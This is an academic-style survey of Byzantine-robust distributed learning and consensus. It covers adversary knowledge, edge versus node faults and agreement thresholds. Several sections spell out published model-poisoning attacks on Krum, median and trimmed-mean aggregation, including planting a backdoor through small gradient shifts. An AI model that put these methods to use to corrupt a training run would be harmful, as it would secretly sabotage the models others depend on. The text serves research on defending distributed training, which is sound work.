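Random guessing would score about 10%, so Krum alone learned essentially nothing under its worst attack. Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with nearest-neighbour mixing, but the geometric median did better with bucketing against three of the five attacks. The figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods, because they record the highest test accuracy at any point in training.

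The trimmed mean already has a κ of the best possible order without mixing, yet mixing raised its worst accuracy from 27.5% to 79.0%. Allouah and colleagues' theory does not explain this improvement, but they suggest that analyzing average inputs instead of the worst possible ones might.

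## What does an omniscient adversary know, and how much does that knowledge matter?

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's guarantee holds against Byzantine workers that know the server's function and every other worker's gradient. Researchers call such an adversary omniscient. The term covers several powers, which vary from paper to paper. Each power matters a great deal for some algorithms and not at all for others.

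### The powers behind the word

The adversary usually knows the algorithm and the network. In the five-worker example, sending (−27, −27) reversed the server's step only because the server took a plain average, so worker E had to know the server's aggregation rule.

The adversary also sees every node's state and every message. E needed the sum of the other four gradients, (12, 12), to choose its message. A *rushing* adversary can see the honest messages of a round before it sends its own in that round. Suppose E is not rushing and has to rely on the previous round's sum, which was (14, 10). It sends (−29, −25), and the mean becomes (−3.4, −2.6) instead of (−3, −3). The step still goes almost exactly the wrong way, because averaging divides E's error in the sum by five.

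All the corrupted nodes may follow one plan, as the workers that sent 590 and 100 did to defeat the simpler alternative to Krum.

The adversary may or may not see an algorithm's random choices. Bucketing, for example, can put 16 workers into 8 random pairs. If the adversary has to choose which 4 workers to corrupt before the server draws the pairs, they land in 4 different pairs with probability 1,120/1,820, or about 62%. If it can choose afterwards, it can always take one worker from each of 4 pairs and so corrupt half of the pairs.

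Authors use *adaptive* adversary to mean either one that picks its targets during a run or one that keeps the same targets but decides what to send based on earlier messages. A mobile attack moves to new nodes or edges between rounds, while a static attack stays put. *Fall of Empires* allows mobile attacks, which are harder to detect because no single worker has to misbehave for long.

Three papers show how much the definitions vary. Blanchard and colleagues study training with a server. In *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures*, Tseng and Vaidya (2014) study nodes that repeatedly combine their neighbours' values while an adversary tampers with the links. In *Broadcast CONGEST Algorithms against Adversarial Edges*, Hitron and Parter (2020) study a source that must get one message to every node, also over corrupted links.

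| | Training with a server (2017) | Combining values over bad links (2014) | Broadcast over bad links (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary controls | f workers | f directed links | t links, in both directions |
| Knows the algorithm and network | yes | yes | yes |
| Sees messages | yes, before sending its own | yes | yes, "up to round r" |
| Sees random choices | not mentioned | not mentioned | yes |
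| Can change targets | not mentioned | yes, every round | no |
| Computing power | not mentioned | not mentioned | unlimited |

The difference over random choices is smaller than it looks, because Tseng and Vaidya's nodes make none. Each node sends its current value and updates it with a fixed function, so an adversary that knows all the states can calculate every message before any node sends it. Rushing gives an adversary an extra advantage only when it could not have predicted the messages, as in stochastic gradient descent, where the mini-batches are random.

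The adversary's knowledge makes no difference to some guarantees. The (f, κ) condition must hold for every possible set of vectors, so it covers anything an omniscient adversary would send, and an ignorant adversary could send the same vectors by luck. Knowledge matters when a guarantee holds only on average or with high probability. Krum's original guarantee, for example, requires the output to point the right way in expectation. Blanchard and colleagues therefore let the Byzantine vectors depend on the honest vectors of the same round. Otherwise their proof would cover only attackers that choose their vectors without seeing the honest ones.

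### What omniscience leaves out

An adversary that can read every message may not be able to change every message. In a node attack, it can read the messages that honest nodes send each other, but it cannot alter them.

When the adversary is omniscient, only some of the network's edges matter. A complete network of ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, has 90 directed edges. Of these, 42 run between honest nodes, 21 from honest to Byzantine nodes, 21 from Byzantine to honest nodes and 6 between Byzantine nodes. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that the edges between Byzantine nodes do not matter. Those nodes already know everything and can already send anything. By the same reasoning, Byzantine nodes learn nothing new from the 21 edges that lead into them from honest nodes, so the adversary can do damage only through the 21 edges that lead out to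 honest nodes. Since a Byzantine node can send each neighbour something different, one with seven honest neighbours can do whatever seven Byzantine nodes with one honest neighbour each could do. If the Byzantine nodes knew only what they received, the 6 edges between them would matter, because the nodes could use them to pool their information.

Knowledge is also different from computing power. A digital signature is data that only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. An adversary that has read every signed message still cannot sign a new one without the private key, and working out that key should take an impractical amount of computation. A model can therefore include both an omniscient adversary and unforgeable signatures, as long as the adversary cannot see the private keys. Tseng and Vaidya's phrase "the states of all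 the nodes", taken literally, would include those keys. Hitron and Parter's adversary could get the keys by trying every possibility, because it has unlimited computing power, or by using the random choices from which nodes would generate them, because it sees those choices. Their algorithms use no authentication, so this doesn't affect them.

### Shifts hidden inside the honest spread

Robust rules ignore vectors that are far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that sends vectors close to the honest ones. Every corrupted worker sends the same vector, with each coordinate equal to μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' values in that coordinate and z is a small number.

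Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the false value becomes the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie even further out. The paper takes 48/50 = 0.96, looks up the point below which 96% of a normal distribution lies, and gets z = 1.75. This is slightly too large, because only 26 workers are honest and on average about one of them will lie beyond 1.75σ. To expect two, the attacker should use 24/26 = 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43. The mistake does little harm to the attack, because overshooting still pushes the median up among the largest honest values. The experiments used at most 1.5σ, to leave room for errors in estimating μ and σ.

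Krum can also select this false vector, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the vectors have d coordinates that vary independently with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ², because both are noisy. The false vector has no noise, so its squared distance from an honest vector is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is also 2dσ² when z = 1. With 51 workers, 10 of them corrupted, Krum selects the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest vector's sum is about 78dσ². A corrupted vector has 9 identical copies at distance zero, which reduces its sum to about 60dσ², so Krum selects it.

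Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, a fifth of them corrupted, and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. Krum lost 66% of that accuracy, Bulyan (which selects vectors by applying Krum repeatedly, then trims each coordinate) lost 52%, and a form of trimmed mean lost 45%. Plain averaging did best, losing 28%, because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. A server could not rely on averaging, however, because the attacker could have one corrupted worker send a huge vector in case the server was using it.

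The attacker needs far less knowledge than an omniscient adversary has. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the corrupted workers can estimate μ and σ from the gradients they would honestly have sent. Twelve corrupted workers can estimate μ to within about σ/√12, or 0.29σ. They do not need to see any honest message. They also do not need to know which of the rules the server uses, because the same vector works against all of them. Baruch and colleagues add that an attacker could carry out the attack by controlling only the communication between the workers and the server.

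Shifts of at most 0.2σ were also enough to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choice when an input carries a particular pattern. On MNIST with a trimmed mean, the model misclassified every test image that carried the pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%, a drop that would be hard to notice from overall accuracy.

None of this contradicts the theorems. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. For Krum, the hypothesis is that the true gradient is longer than η√d·σ, where η depends on the number of workers and how many of them are Byzantine. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives an η of about 19.6. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate has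 length √d·σ, so under that hypothesis it would be at most about 5% of the gradient's length and fairly harmless. The reviewer's point is fair, but Krum's guarantee then holds only when gradients are much less noisy than they may be in training.

### Reversing the direction of the step

*Fall of Empires* considers direction instead of distance. If the server steps against a vector R with a small step size η, the cost changes by about

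−η · ⟨∇F(x), R⟩.

The inner product ⟨∇F(x), R⟩ is positive when R points less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. If the attacker makes it negative, the step increases the loss.

Suppose three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two Byzantine workers report −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. It is 0.2 away from the honest mean, so it might well satisfy a bound on distance, but it has the wrong sign.

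*Fall of Empires* proves that when there is one fewer Byzantine worker than honest workers, the Byzantine workers can make the expected inner product between the median and the true gradient negative if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is 0.29σ. Training eventually meets this condition, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the mini-batch noise remains.

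In the attack on Krum, each Byzantine worker sends the same short vector, −ε times the honest mean, with a small ε. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by its distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. Ten of a Byzantine vector's neighbours are exact copies of it, so only two of its distances are non-zero, while an honest vector may have 12 non-zero distances.

*Fall of Empires* assumes that Byzantine workers can spy on any honest worker or server. To attack the median, they need only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient and a number too large for an honest worker to send. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and 12 Byzantine workers estimate the signs by averaging their own honest gradients. If a coordinate of the gradient is as large as σ, they get its sign wrong about once in 3,700 times. If it is 0.1σ, they get it wrong 36% of the time,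 but such a coordinate contributes little to the inner product. Their attack moves the median to the most extreme of the 13 honest values, which is about 1.67σ from the mean on average, enough to reverse even a coordinate as large as σ. So if all the workers have similar data, the Byzantine workers can learn most of what they need from their own.

### How much does partial knowledge cost an attacker?

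*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compares attackers with full and partial knowledge in federated learning, where the workers are devices or organisations that keep their data private. The attacker tries to push each parameter in the opposite direction to the one it would have moved in without the attack. Against a trimmed mean, an attacker with full knowledge sends values just beyond the largest or smallest honest one. An attacker that knows only its own workers' data uses it to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean, which will very probably lie beyond the honest range.

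They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them compromised. The table gives the share of test images the model got wrong. In the label-flipping attack, the compromised workers follow the algorithm but swap the labels on their data.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
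| Median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

Attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as well as those with full knowledge against Krum, but much worse against the trimmed mean. The gap for the trimmed mean was not always large. With a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the trimmed mean's error was 26% when the attacker had partial knowledge and 28% when it had full knowledge.

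Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), separated knowledge of the honest gradients from knowledge of the server's rule. They trained a network called VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the workers malicious. These are the percentage points of accuracy that the model lost under the most damaging attack for each kind of attacker:

| Rule | Knows rule and honest gradients | Knows rule only | Knows honest gradients only | Knows neither |
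|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 49.1 | 32.2 | 28.7 | 25.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 | 32.3 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 37.2 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| Median | 34.5 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 34.0 |

An attacker's knowledge nearly doubled the damage to Krum but made little difference to the other rules. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to Krum's output being a single vector, so an attacker with exact knowledge can fine-tune one that Krum will select. The other rules combine several vectors, and even an omniscient attacker cannot remove the influence of the honest ones. Differences of a few points may not be meaningful, since each figure is an average of three runs and attackers with less knowledge sometimes did better.

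These attackers still had a good sample of the data, because they controlled a fifth of the workers. An attacker with one or two workers out of a hundred would have a much smaller sample, so full knowledge might make a bigger difference.

### Is the model too pessimistic?

Many researchers who study these attacks consider full knowledge unrealistic in federated learning. Fang and colleagues say that it has limited applicability in practice and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) calls it a strong and impractical assumption. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues criticise many existing attacks for assuming that the attacker knows every honest update, and others for assuming that it has a large dataset. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) say more broadly that the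 real impact of poisoning on federated systems in production "is not fully understood".

The experiments show that attackers often don't need full knowledge. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative attack that needs no data at all.

More generally, a worst-case guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing against known attacks cannot do. When Fang and colleagues had compromised workers send random vectors with a realistic mean and spread, Krum's error on MNIST was 13%, no worse than without an attack. An engineer who had tested only this attack would have concluded that Krum was safe, but a better-designed one raised the error to 80%. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that real attackers may also change tactics when they realise their current ones are failing.

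This answer is right in principle but somewhat weaker in practice. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all had worst-case guarantees before the 2019 attacks, which still did serious damage. A guarantee covers unknown attacks only while its other conditions hold, and even then it may allow a large error. Fang and colleagues note that the published error rates for the median and trimmed mean ignore constant factors, which can greatly affect a real model.

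Protection against the worst case also costs accuracy, which is wasted if the real attackers can do much less than the model allows.

### Label poisoning

Some attackers are limited. In data poisoning, a corrupted node follows the algorithm but trains on false data. In label poisoning, only the labels are false, as when users of a social network mark harmful posts as safe to spoil a moderation model.

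*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies label poisoning in networks without a server, where every node combines its neighbours' models with its own. It compares robust rules with a weighted mean whose weights leave the network-wide average unchanged.

Let δ be the fraction of poisoned nodes, and suppose that no poisoned gradient is further than A from the honest mean gradient. The mean over all nodes is then off by at most δA, so its squared error is of order δ²A², whatever the shape of the network. The best robust rule in the class that Peng and colleagues analyse has a squared error of order δ_max²ξ². Here ξ limits how far an honest gradient can be from the honest mean, and δ_max is the largest fraction of poisoned nodes that any honest node has among its inputs, counting itself. They show that A and ξ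 are of similar size when the nodes have very different data, so in that case the mean has the smaller error if δ < δ_max. With one poisoned node out of ten, δ is 0.1. If some honest node combines three models and one is poisoned, δ_max is one third, and the robust rule's squared error is about 11 times that of the mean, ignoring constants.

Their experiments used ten nodes, one of them with flipped labels. When all nodes had similar data, robust rules did as well as the mean or better. When each node had different classes of images, the weighted mean was among the best methods on one network and clearly the best on two others. One of those two networks was a line in which the poisoned node separated the honest nodes into two groups. The poisoned node still followed the algorithm, so with a weighted mean it kept mixing the models from both sides and passing on the result. Several robust rules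 lost much of their accuracy on the line.

This supports the objection that planning for the worst case can make a system less accurate against the attacks it faces. But the mean is safe only because A is finite, and a Byzantine node would have no such limit. Choosing the mean therefore makes sense only if something prevents the attacker from changing the messages as well as the labels, which Peng and colleagues' result assumes.

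## What changes when the adversary corrupts edges instead of nodes?

In an edge attack, every node has sound data and follows the algorithm, but the adversary alters some messages in transit. This violates assumption A1 of the generals' problem, that the network delivers every message correctly. Label poisoning is different because a node accurately reports results computed from false data.

### A fault as a pair of messages

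Santoro and Widmayer (2007), in *Agreement in synchronous networks with ubiquitous faults*, describe what happens on an edge in one round by a pair (α, β). The sender sent α and the receiver received β, and the symbol Ω stands for no message. The edge is faulty in that round if α ≠ β, which can happen in three ways:

| Fault | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | a message | Ω |
| Addition | Ω | a message |
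| Corruption | a message | a different message |

Santoro and Widmayer call the faults Byzantine when omissions, corruptions and additions can all occur. In a synchronous network, a receiver that expects a message notices an omission but may be unable to detect a corruption. An addition may be noise that the receiver mistakes for a message, or a message that an outsider inserted. In most training algorithms, every node sends a vector to every neighbour in every round, so a false message always replaces a real one and additions cannot occur.

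The definition does not specify which end of the edge is at fault. It includes node faults as a special case because the rest of the network cannot distinguish a crashed node from a working node whose messages are all lost, or a Byzantine node from an honest one whose outgoing messages are all altered in transit.

### Static and mobile attacks

When an attack is static, meaning it stays on the same edges, a node that catches a false message can ignore that edge from then on. This gives no protection in the next round against a mobile attack, which can move to other edges, and the node may lose an edge that now works.

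Santoro and Widmayer show that exact agreement can be much harder when the adversary can choose different edges in each round. In a four-dimensional hypercube, each of the 16 nodes has four neighbours. If the adversary deletes the four messages sent by the same node in every round, the other 15 can still agree, by Dolev's result. If it can delete any four messages in each round, no algorithm can guarantee that even nine of the 16 nodes agree. Roughly, the adversary can silence whichever node's messages would have settled the outcome in that round. If it can also alter and insert messages, two per round are enough to rule out this guarantee.

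Mobility matters less to an algorithm that does not try to remember which edges were bad. A node that applies a trimmed mean starts afresh in every round, so only the number of false messages in that round matters. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm of this kind for training without a server, and places no limit on how often the attack moves. It argues that a static analysis would have to treat every edge the adversary ever touched as permanently bad. If a node has nine incoming edges and the adversary corrupts a different one in each round, that analysis leaves the node with no usable edge after nine rounds, although eight of its nine messages were genuine every time. The paper does not claim that a moving attack does more damage than the worst static one.

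### Three budgets

An adversary that could alter every message could stop the nodes from learning anything about each other, so every model sets an attack budget. It may limit:

- the total number of corrupted edges per round,
- the number of corrupted incoming edges per receiver,
- the number of corrupted outgoing edges per sender.

Tseng and Vaidya limit the total, as do Hitron and Parter. *RESIST* limits the incoming edges to b per receiver. Schmid, Weiss and Keidar, in *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus Under Link Failures*, limit both incoming and outgoing edges. In a complete network of ten nodes, which has 90 edges, the budgets compare as follows:

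| Budget per round | Most edges corrupted | Can falsify everything one node sends? | Can falsify everything one node receives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 edges in total | 9 | yes | yes |
| 1 incoming edge per receiver | 10 | yes | no |
| 1 outgoing edge per sender | 10 | no | yes |
| 1 incoming and 1 outgoing edge per node | 10 | no | no |

Limiting how many of each node's incoming edges the adversary can corrupt protects receivers. With b = 1, each node still gets eight genuine messages out of nine, but the false ones may all come from the same sender. A limit on corrupted outgoing edges protects senders in the same way, so both limits are needed to protect every node as a sender and a receiver.

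The last two limits apply to the same edges, because every edge leaves one node and arrives at another. Suppose there are ten nodes, and the adversary may corrupt up to three incoming edges per receiver but only one outgoing edge per sender. It can then corrupt at most ten edges in total, rather than the 30 that the receiver limit alone would allow, but three of those ten can still lead to the same receiver.

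A limit per node allows far more corruption than a small fixed total. With 100 nodes and a limit of ten corrupted incoming edges and ten corrupted outgoing edges per node, the adversary can corrupt 1,000 of the 9,900 edges in every round. Schmid and colleagues prove that nodes can still reach agreement when the number of faulty edges is proportional to n² and the faulty edges change from round to round, as long as both limits hold.

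### What each adversary controls

A node attack gives the adversary control of a node's data and state as well as its messages. An edge attack leaves the sender's state as the algorithm computed it, and the sender continues from that state in the next round. Fang, Dixit and colleagues point out that a node takes its gradient step without using any messages, so an edge adversary can influence only the model from which the step starts, not the step itself.

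An edge attack changes which nodes an algorithm's guarantee should cover. If three of ten nodes are Byzantine, the guarantee can cover only the other seven, because the three may output anything. In an edge attack all ten nodes are honest, so the guarantee should cover all ten. Even a node whose outgoing messages are all false may still receive genuine ones, and it needs a correct result as much as any other node. Whether an algorithm can provide this depends on how much the adversary can corrupt. An adversary that can delete everything one node sends can make that node look crashed, so Santoro and Widmayer also study weaker forms of agreement, in which only k of the n nodes have to decide on the same value.

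An edge attack also changes the training objective. All the data are sound, so the nodes should find the x that minimises the average cost over all nodes, rather than over only the honest nodes as they do when some nodes are Byzantine.

Corrupting edges can make the problem harder than corrupting nodes, even when the messages are the same, because an honest node's cost function still counts when its edges are corrupted. Suppose ten nodes have cost functions ½(x − aᵢ)², where a₁ = 10 and the other nine values are 0. If node 1 is Byzantine, its cost function doesn't count and the right answer is 0. If node 1 is honest and the adversary corrupts its outgoing edges, the right answer is 1, the mean of all ten values. But the adversary can replace everything node 1 sends with what it would have sent if a₁ were 0. The other nine nodes then receive the same messages as they would with a₁ = 0 and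 no attack, when the right answer is 0. They must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them they are off by at least ½.

The attack needs only one bad incoming edge per receiver. Therefore, if the nodes' data differ and the adversary can keep one node's data from everyone else, no algorithm can reach the exact average over all nodes. Fang, Dixit and colleagues accept this limit and prove a bound on their algorithm's distance from the target. The bound depends on how much the nodes' cost functions differ.

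### Charging bad edges to nodes

When a line fails, Lamport and colleagues count it as a failed node, because with oral messages their algorithms cannot tell the two apart. Several failed lines attached to the same processor count as one failure. (With signed messages, a failed line has the same effect as a missing one.)

This accounting works well when the bad edges meet at a few nodes, but badly when they are spread out. For example, if the adversary corrupts the directed ring of edges 1→2, 2→3, ..., 9→10, 10→1 in a complete network of ten nodes, each node receives one false message and eight genuine ones.

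To describe these faults as node faults, we must count at least one endpoint of every bad edge as Byzantine. Each node is an endpoint of only two of the ten bad edges, so we must count at least five nodes, and nodes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are enough. Agreement among ten nodes tolerates only three Byzantine nodes, so its guarantee no longer applies. If we may count only senders as Byzantine, we must count all ten nodes.

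Schmid and colleagues make the same point with a ring of four nodes, each of which misses one message. If each missed message is blamed on its sender, all four nodes are faulty. If it can be blamed on either the sender or the receiver, at most two nodes are correct, which is less than a majority. Yet their bounds show that ten nodes can agree when each has at most one bad incoming and one bad outgoing edge per round, even if those edges keep changing. Attributing edge faults to nodes therefore fails in the ring, but agreement is still possible when edges are faulty.

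Counting edge faults as node faults works even less well in a mobile attack, because a node counted as faulty once usually stays faulty for the rest of the run. Suppose the nodes are arranged in a circle, and in round k the adversary corrupts the edge from each node to the node k places ahead. Each node still has one corrupted incoming edge and one corrupted outgoing edge per round.

| Rounds so far | Fewest nodes to blame |
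|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 |

After five rounds, every pair of nodes has had a bad edge between them, so at most one node can avoid being counted as faulty. Schmid and Weiss (2001), in *Consensus with Oral/Written Messages*, call this the "exhaustion" of non-faulty nodes. They also object to blaming either node, because the sender did nothing wrong and the receiver's processor is still running the algorithm correctly.

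Accidental faults spread out in much the same way. Schmid and colleagues calculate how likely a model's assumptions are to hold if every edge fails independently with the same probability. Suppose 40 nodes run for two rounds and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. If lost messages are attributed to faulty nodes, the chance that at least 20 nodes count as non-faulty is below one in 10²³ by their formula. Agreement is still possible if no node loses more than 19 of its 39 incoming or 39 outgoing messages in either round, and the chance that any node exceeds that limit is below one in ten million.

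This comparison assumes independent losses. If most losses came from a few broken network cards, blaming nodes would be a reasonable description.

### Turning a node attack into an edge attack

In the other direction, a node attack is easy to convert into an edge attack. Each Byzantine node is replaced with an honest one whose outgoing edges are all corrupted, so that the other nodes receive the same messages as before. If there are at most b Byzantine nodes, each receiver has at most b corrupted incoming edges, so this is a static edge attack within an incoming budget of b.

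The training objective also has to change, because the imaginary honest nodes should not contribute any data. Fang, Dixit and colleagues therefore give each faulty node a constant cost function, whose gradient is zero. If r of the M nodes are honest, the average cost over all M nodes is then r/M times the honest average, plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. Only the honest nodes have to agree on a model.

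The next step is to show that the faulty nodes' values drop out of the honest nodes' updates. In *RESIST*, a node trims only the values it receives, then averages the rest with its own value. Suppose b = 1 and node A holds 2. It receives 1, 4 and 5 from the honest nodes B, C and D, and 3 from the faulty node E. Node A discards 1 and 5 and gets

(2 + 4 + 3)/3 = 3.

The false 3 has survived, but it lies between two honest values and equals ½ · 1 + ½ · 5. We can therefore write the same result using honest values alone:

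⅓ · 2 + ⅙ · 1 + ⅓ · 4 + ⅙ · 5 = 3.

This always works because, as with a server, trimming leaves only values within the honest range.

Now put all the nodes' values for one coordinate in a column, with the honest nodes first. One round of communication multiplies that column by a matrix of weights with four blocks:

| | Weight on honest nodes | Weight on faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **New values of honest nodes** | P | 0 |
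| **New values of faulty nodes** | Q | R |

Node A's row, for example, is (⅓, ⅙, ⅓, ⅙, 0). The product of two matrices of this form has the top right block P₁ · 0 + 0 · R₂ = 0, so the honest nodes' values depend only on each other, however many rounds pass. Gradient steps don't change this, because each node takes its own. The honest nodes therefore follow the same kind of update as in an edge attack, and the convergence theorems for edge attacks apply to them.

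The attack can still do harm despite the zero block, because the adversary influences the weights in P. If E sends 100 instead of 3, node A discards 1 and 100 and averages 2, 4 and 5 to get 3.67. A's row becomes (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0), so B's value no longer has any influence.

Fang, Dixit and colleagues stress that the embedding is "purely analytical". The constant cost functions exist only in the proof, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the faulty nodes. The construction also covers only a fixed set of faulty nodes. It extends a guarantee for edge attacks to node attacks but does not show that the two attacks are the same.

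### Why the reverse translation fails

We can treat an edge attack as a node attack by counting one endpoint of each corrupted edge as Byzantine. On the ring, this gives more Byzantine nodes than the algorithm can tolerate. In a mobile attack, where the corrupted edges change over time, nearly all nodes can eventually count as Byzantine.

Even when we can attribute every corrupted edge to a few nodes and treat those nodes as Byzantine, the resulting guarantee excludes them, although they are honest. Suppose the adversary permanently corrupts three edges among ten nodes, 1→2, 3→4 and 5→6. If we treat the senders as Byzantine, an algorithm that tolerates three Byzantine nodes guarantees agreement among the other seven, but guarantees nothing for nodes 1, 3 and 5.

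We can repair this case for exact agreement. If we blame the receivers instead, nodes 1, 3 and 5 must agree with nodes 7 to 10. Both descriptions fit the same run, and nodes 7 to 10 belong to both groups, so all ten nodes agree. The repair fails if the adversary corrupts all nine edges out of node 1, because any set of three or fewer nodes that we could blame for them must include node 1.

Training is harder to repair because neither way of treating corrupted edges as faulty nodes gives a guarantee about the average loss over all ten nodes. If the senders are treated as faulty, the guarantee covers only the average over one group of seven nodes, and if the receivers are, it covers only the average over a different seven.

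Treating a corrupted edge as a Byzantine worker comes closest to working when there is a central server. Each worker has a single edge to the server, so corrupting f of those edges leaves the server with n − f genuine vectors, just as f Byzantine workers would. An (f, κ)-robust rule limits the error whichever vectors are genuine, so its bound holds in every round even if the adversary switches edges between rounds. The target still differs, because it now includes the data of the workers whose messages the adversary altered. According to Fang, Dixit and colleagues, a 2014 paper by Nadendla and colleagues treats edge attacks as a subset of Byzantine attacks but assumes that the attacker cannot switch between links.

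### Which adversary is stronger?

The answer depends on the budget. Three Byzantine nodes in a complete network of ten have 21 edges to the honest nodes. Compared with them, an edge adversary may be weaker, stronger or simply different:

| Edge budget per round | Compared with three Byzantine nodes |
|---|---|
| 3 edges in total, always the same | Weaker: three Byzantine senders could do all this and more |
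| 21 edges in total | Stronger: it can falsify all the same messages or choose others |
| 3 incoming edges per receiver | Stronger: it can falsify all the same messages, and up to 30 in all |
| 3 incoming and 3 outgoing edges per node | Neither: it cannot falsify everything one node sends, but it can spread faults so widely that we must blame eight nodes |

When the adversary can corrupt a given fraction of the nodes or edges, rather than a given number, the comparison also depends on how many neighbours each node has. In *Constant Degree Networks for Almost-Everywhere Reliable Transmission*, Bafna and Minzer (2025) design sparse networks in which most nodes can still exchange messages reliably under attack. They consider control of a fraction of the edges more powerful than control of a fraction of the nodes, since an adversary that controls edges can corrupt every edge at a node or choose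 edges elsewhere in the network. On networks where each node has a small, fixed number of neighbours, the two kinds of adversary are equivalent up to constant factors.

We can treat bad links as bad nodes by counting one end of each as faulty, but the number of nodes this requires can grow with the number of neighbours each node has. Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes and the adversary corrupts 1% of its links, each in both directions. If every node has four neighbours, 20 of the 2,000 links are bad, so we count at most 20 nodes as faulty, or 2%. If every node has 100 neighbours, 500 of the 50,000 links are bad, and if no two of them share an end, we must count 500 nodes as faulty, half the network. Bafna and Minzer report that the leading designs of 2010 and 2020, whose degree grew with the logarithm of the network's size or a power of that logarithm, tolerated a constant fraction of bad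 nodes but not of bad edges. A 2024 design was the first with such a degree to tolerate a constant fraction of bad edges efficiently.

Limiting how many of each sender's outgoing edges the adversary can corrupt can make it weaker. Schmid and colleagues measure the damage by the number of rounds that agreement takes, and conclude that a sender does as much damage as a Byzantine node only once it can give false information to a majority of the non-faulty nodes. With two Byzantine nodes, agreement takes three rounds in the worst case. Two rounds are enough in a system of nine nodes where two of them can each mislead at most two receivers per round.

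A real network may have faulty nodes and faulty edges at the same time. *On the impact of link faults on Byzantine agreement* derives a tight bound for agreement in that case and finds that it is not necessarily the sum of the separate bounds for nodes and edges. A designer therefore cannot work out how many nodes a system needs just by adding the requirements for each kind of fault.

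## How many corrupted messages can exact agreement survive?

Two nodes connected by a link that may lose messages cannot guarantee exact agreement. Akkoyunlu and colleagues described the problem in 1975, and in 1978 Gray turned it into a paradox about two generals who want to attack together or not at all, but whose messengers may be captured by the enemy.

Each general has an input of 1 if ready to attack and 0 if not. Both must output the same value. If both inputs are 0, they must output 0, and if both are 1 and every message arrives, they must output 1. No algorithm can do this. The proof, as Schmid and colleagues present it, works by deleting one message at a time.

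When both inputs are 1 and every message arrives, both generals output 1 after finitely many messages. If we delete the last message, its sender notices no difference and still outputs 1, so the other general must also output 1. (The other general may send extra messages when the expected one doesn't arrive, but the sender has already decided by then, so we can delete those too.) Repeating this until no messages remain gives a run in which both generals output 1 without receiving anything.

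Next, change the second general's input to 0. The first general notices nothing and outputs 1, so the second must do the same. Then change the first general's input to 0 as well. This time the second general notices nothing and outputs 1, so both generals attack even though both inputs are 0, which breaks the rules.

This proof lets the adversary delete everything, but Schmid and colleagues show that a much weaker adversary is enough to prevent agreement. Two nodes cannot agree even if the adversary can delete at most one of their two messages in each round, whichever it chooses. They can agree if all losses are in the same direction, even if they don't know which direction it is. To do so, node 1 sends its value, and node 2 adopts it if it arrives. Node 2 then sends its current value, and node 1 adopts that if it arrives.

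Godard and Peters (2011), in *Consensus vs Broadcast in Communication Networks with Arbitrary Mobile Omission Faults*, describe a case in which exactly one of the two messages gets through in every round. One round is enough for the two nodes to agree. A node that receives a value adopts it, and a node that receives nothing keeps its own value, because its message must have arrived. Certain loss is therefore easier to handle than possible loss, where a sender cannot tell whether the other node has its value.

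### Thresholds for faults that move

In a larger network, messages can take several routes, so the nodes can tolerate some faults. Santoro and Widmayer let the adversary choose a fixed number of faulty messages anywhere in the network, and choose again each round. Their thresholds depend on the degree d (the largest number of neighbours any node has) and the edge-connectivity c (the smallest number of links whose removal splits the network).

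Researchers study when all nodes can agree and when even a "strong majority" of ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 nodes cannot (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). Agreement among fewer nodes needs no communication, because if every node outputs its own input, at least half the outputs match.

| Possible faults | All nodes can agree despite | Even a strong majority is impossible with |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions only | any number | – |
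| Additions only | any number | – |
| Omissions, alone or with one other kind | c − 1 per round | d per round |
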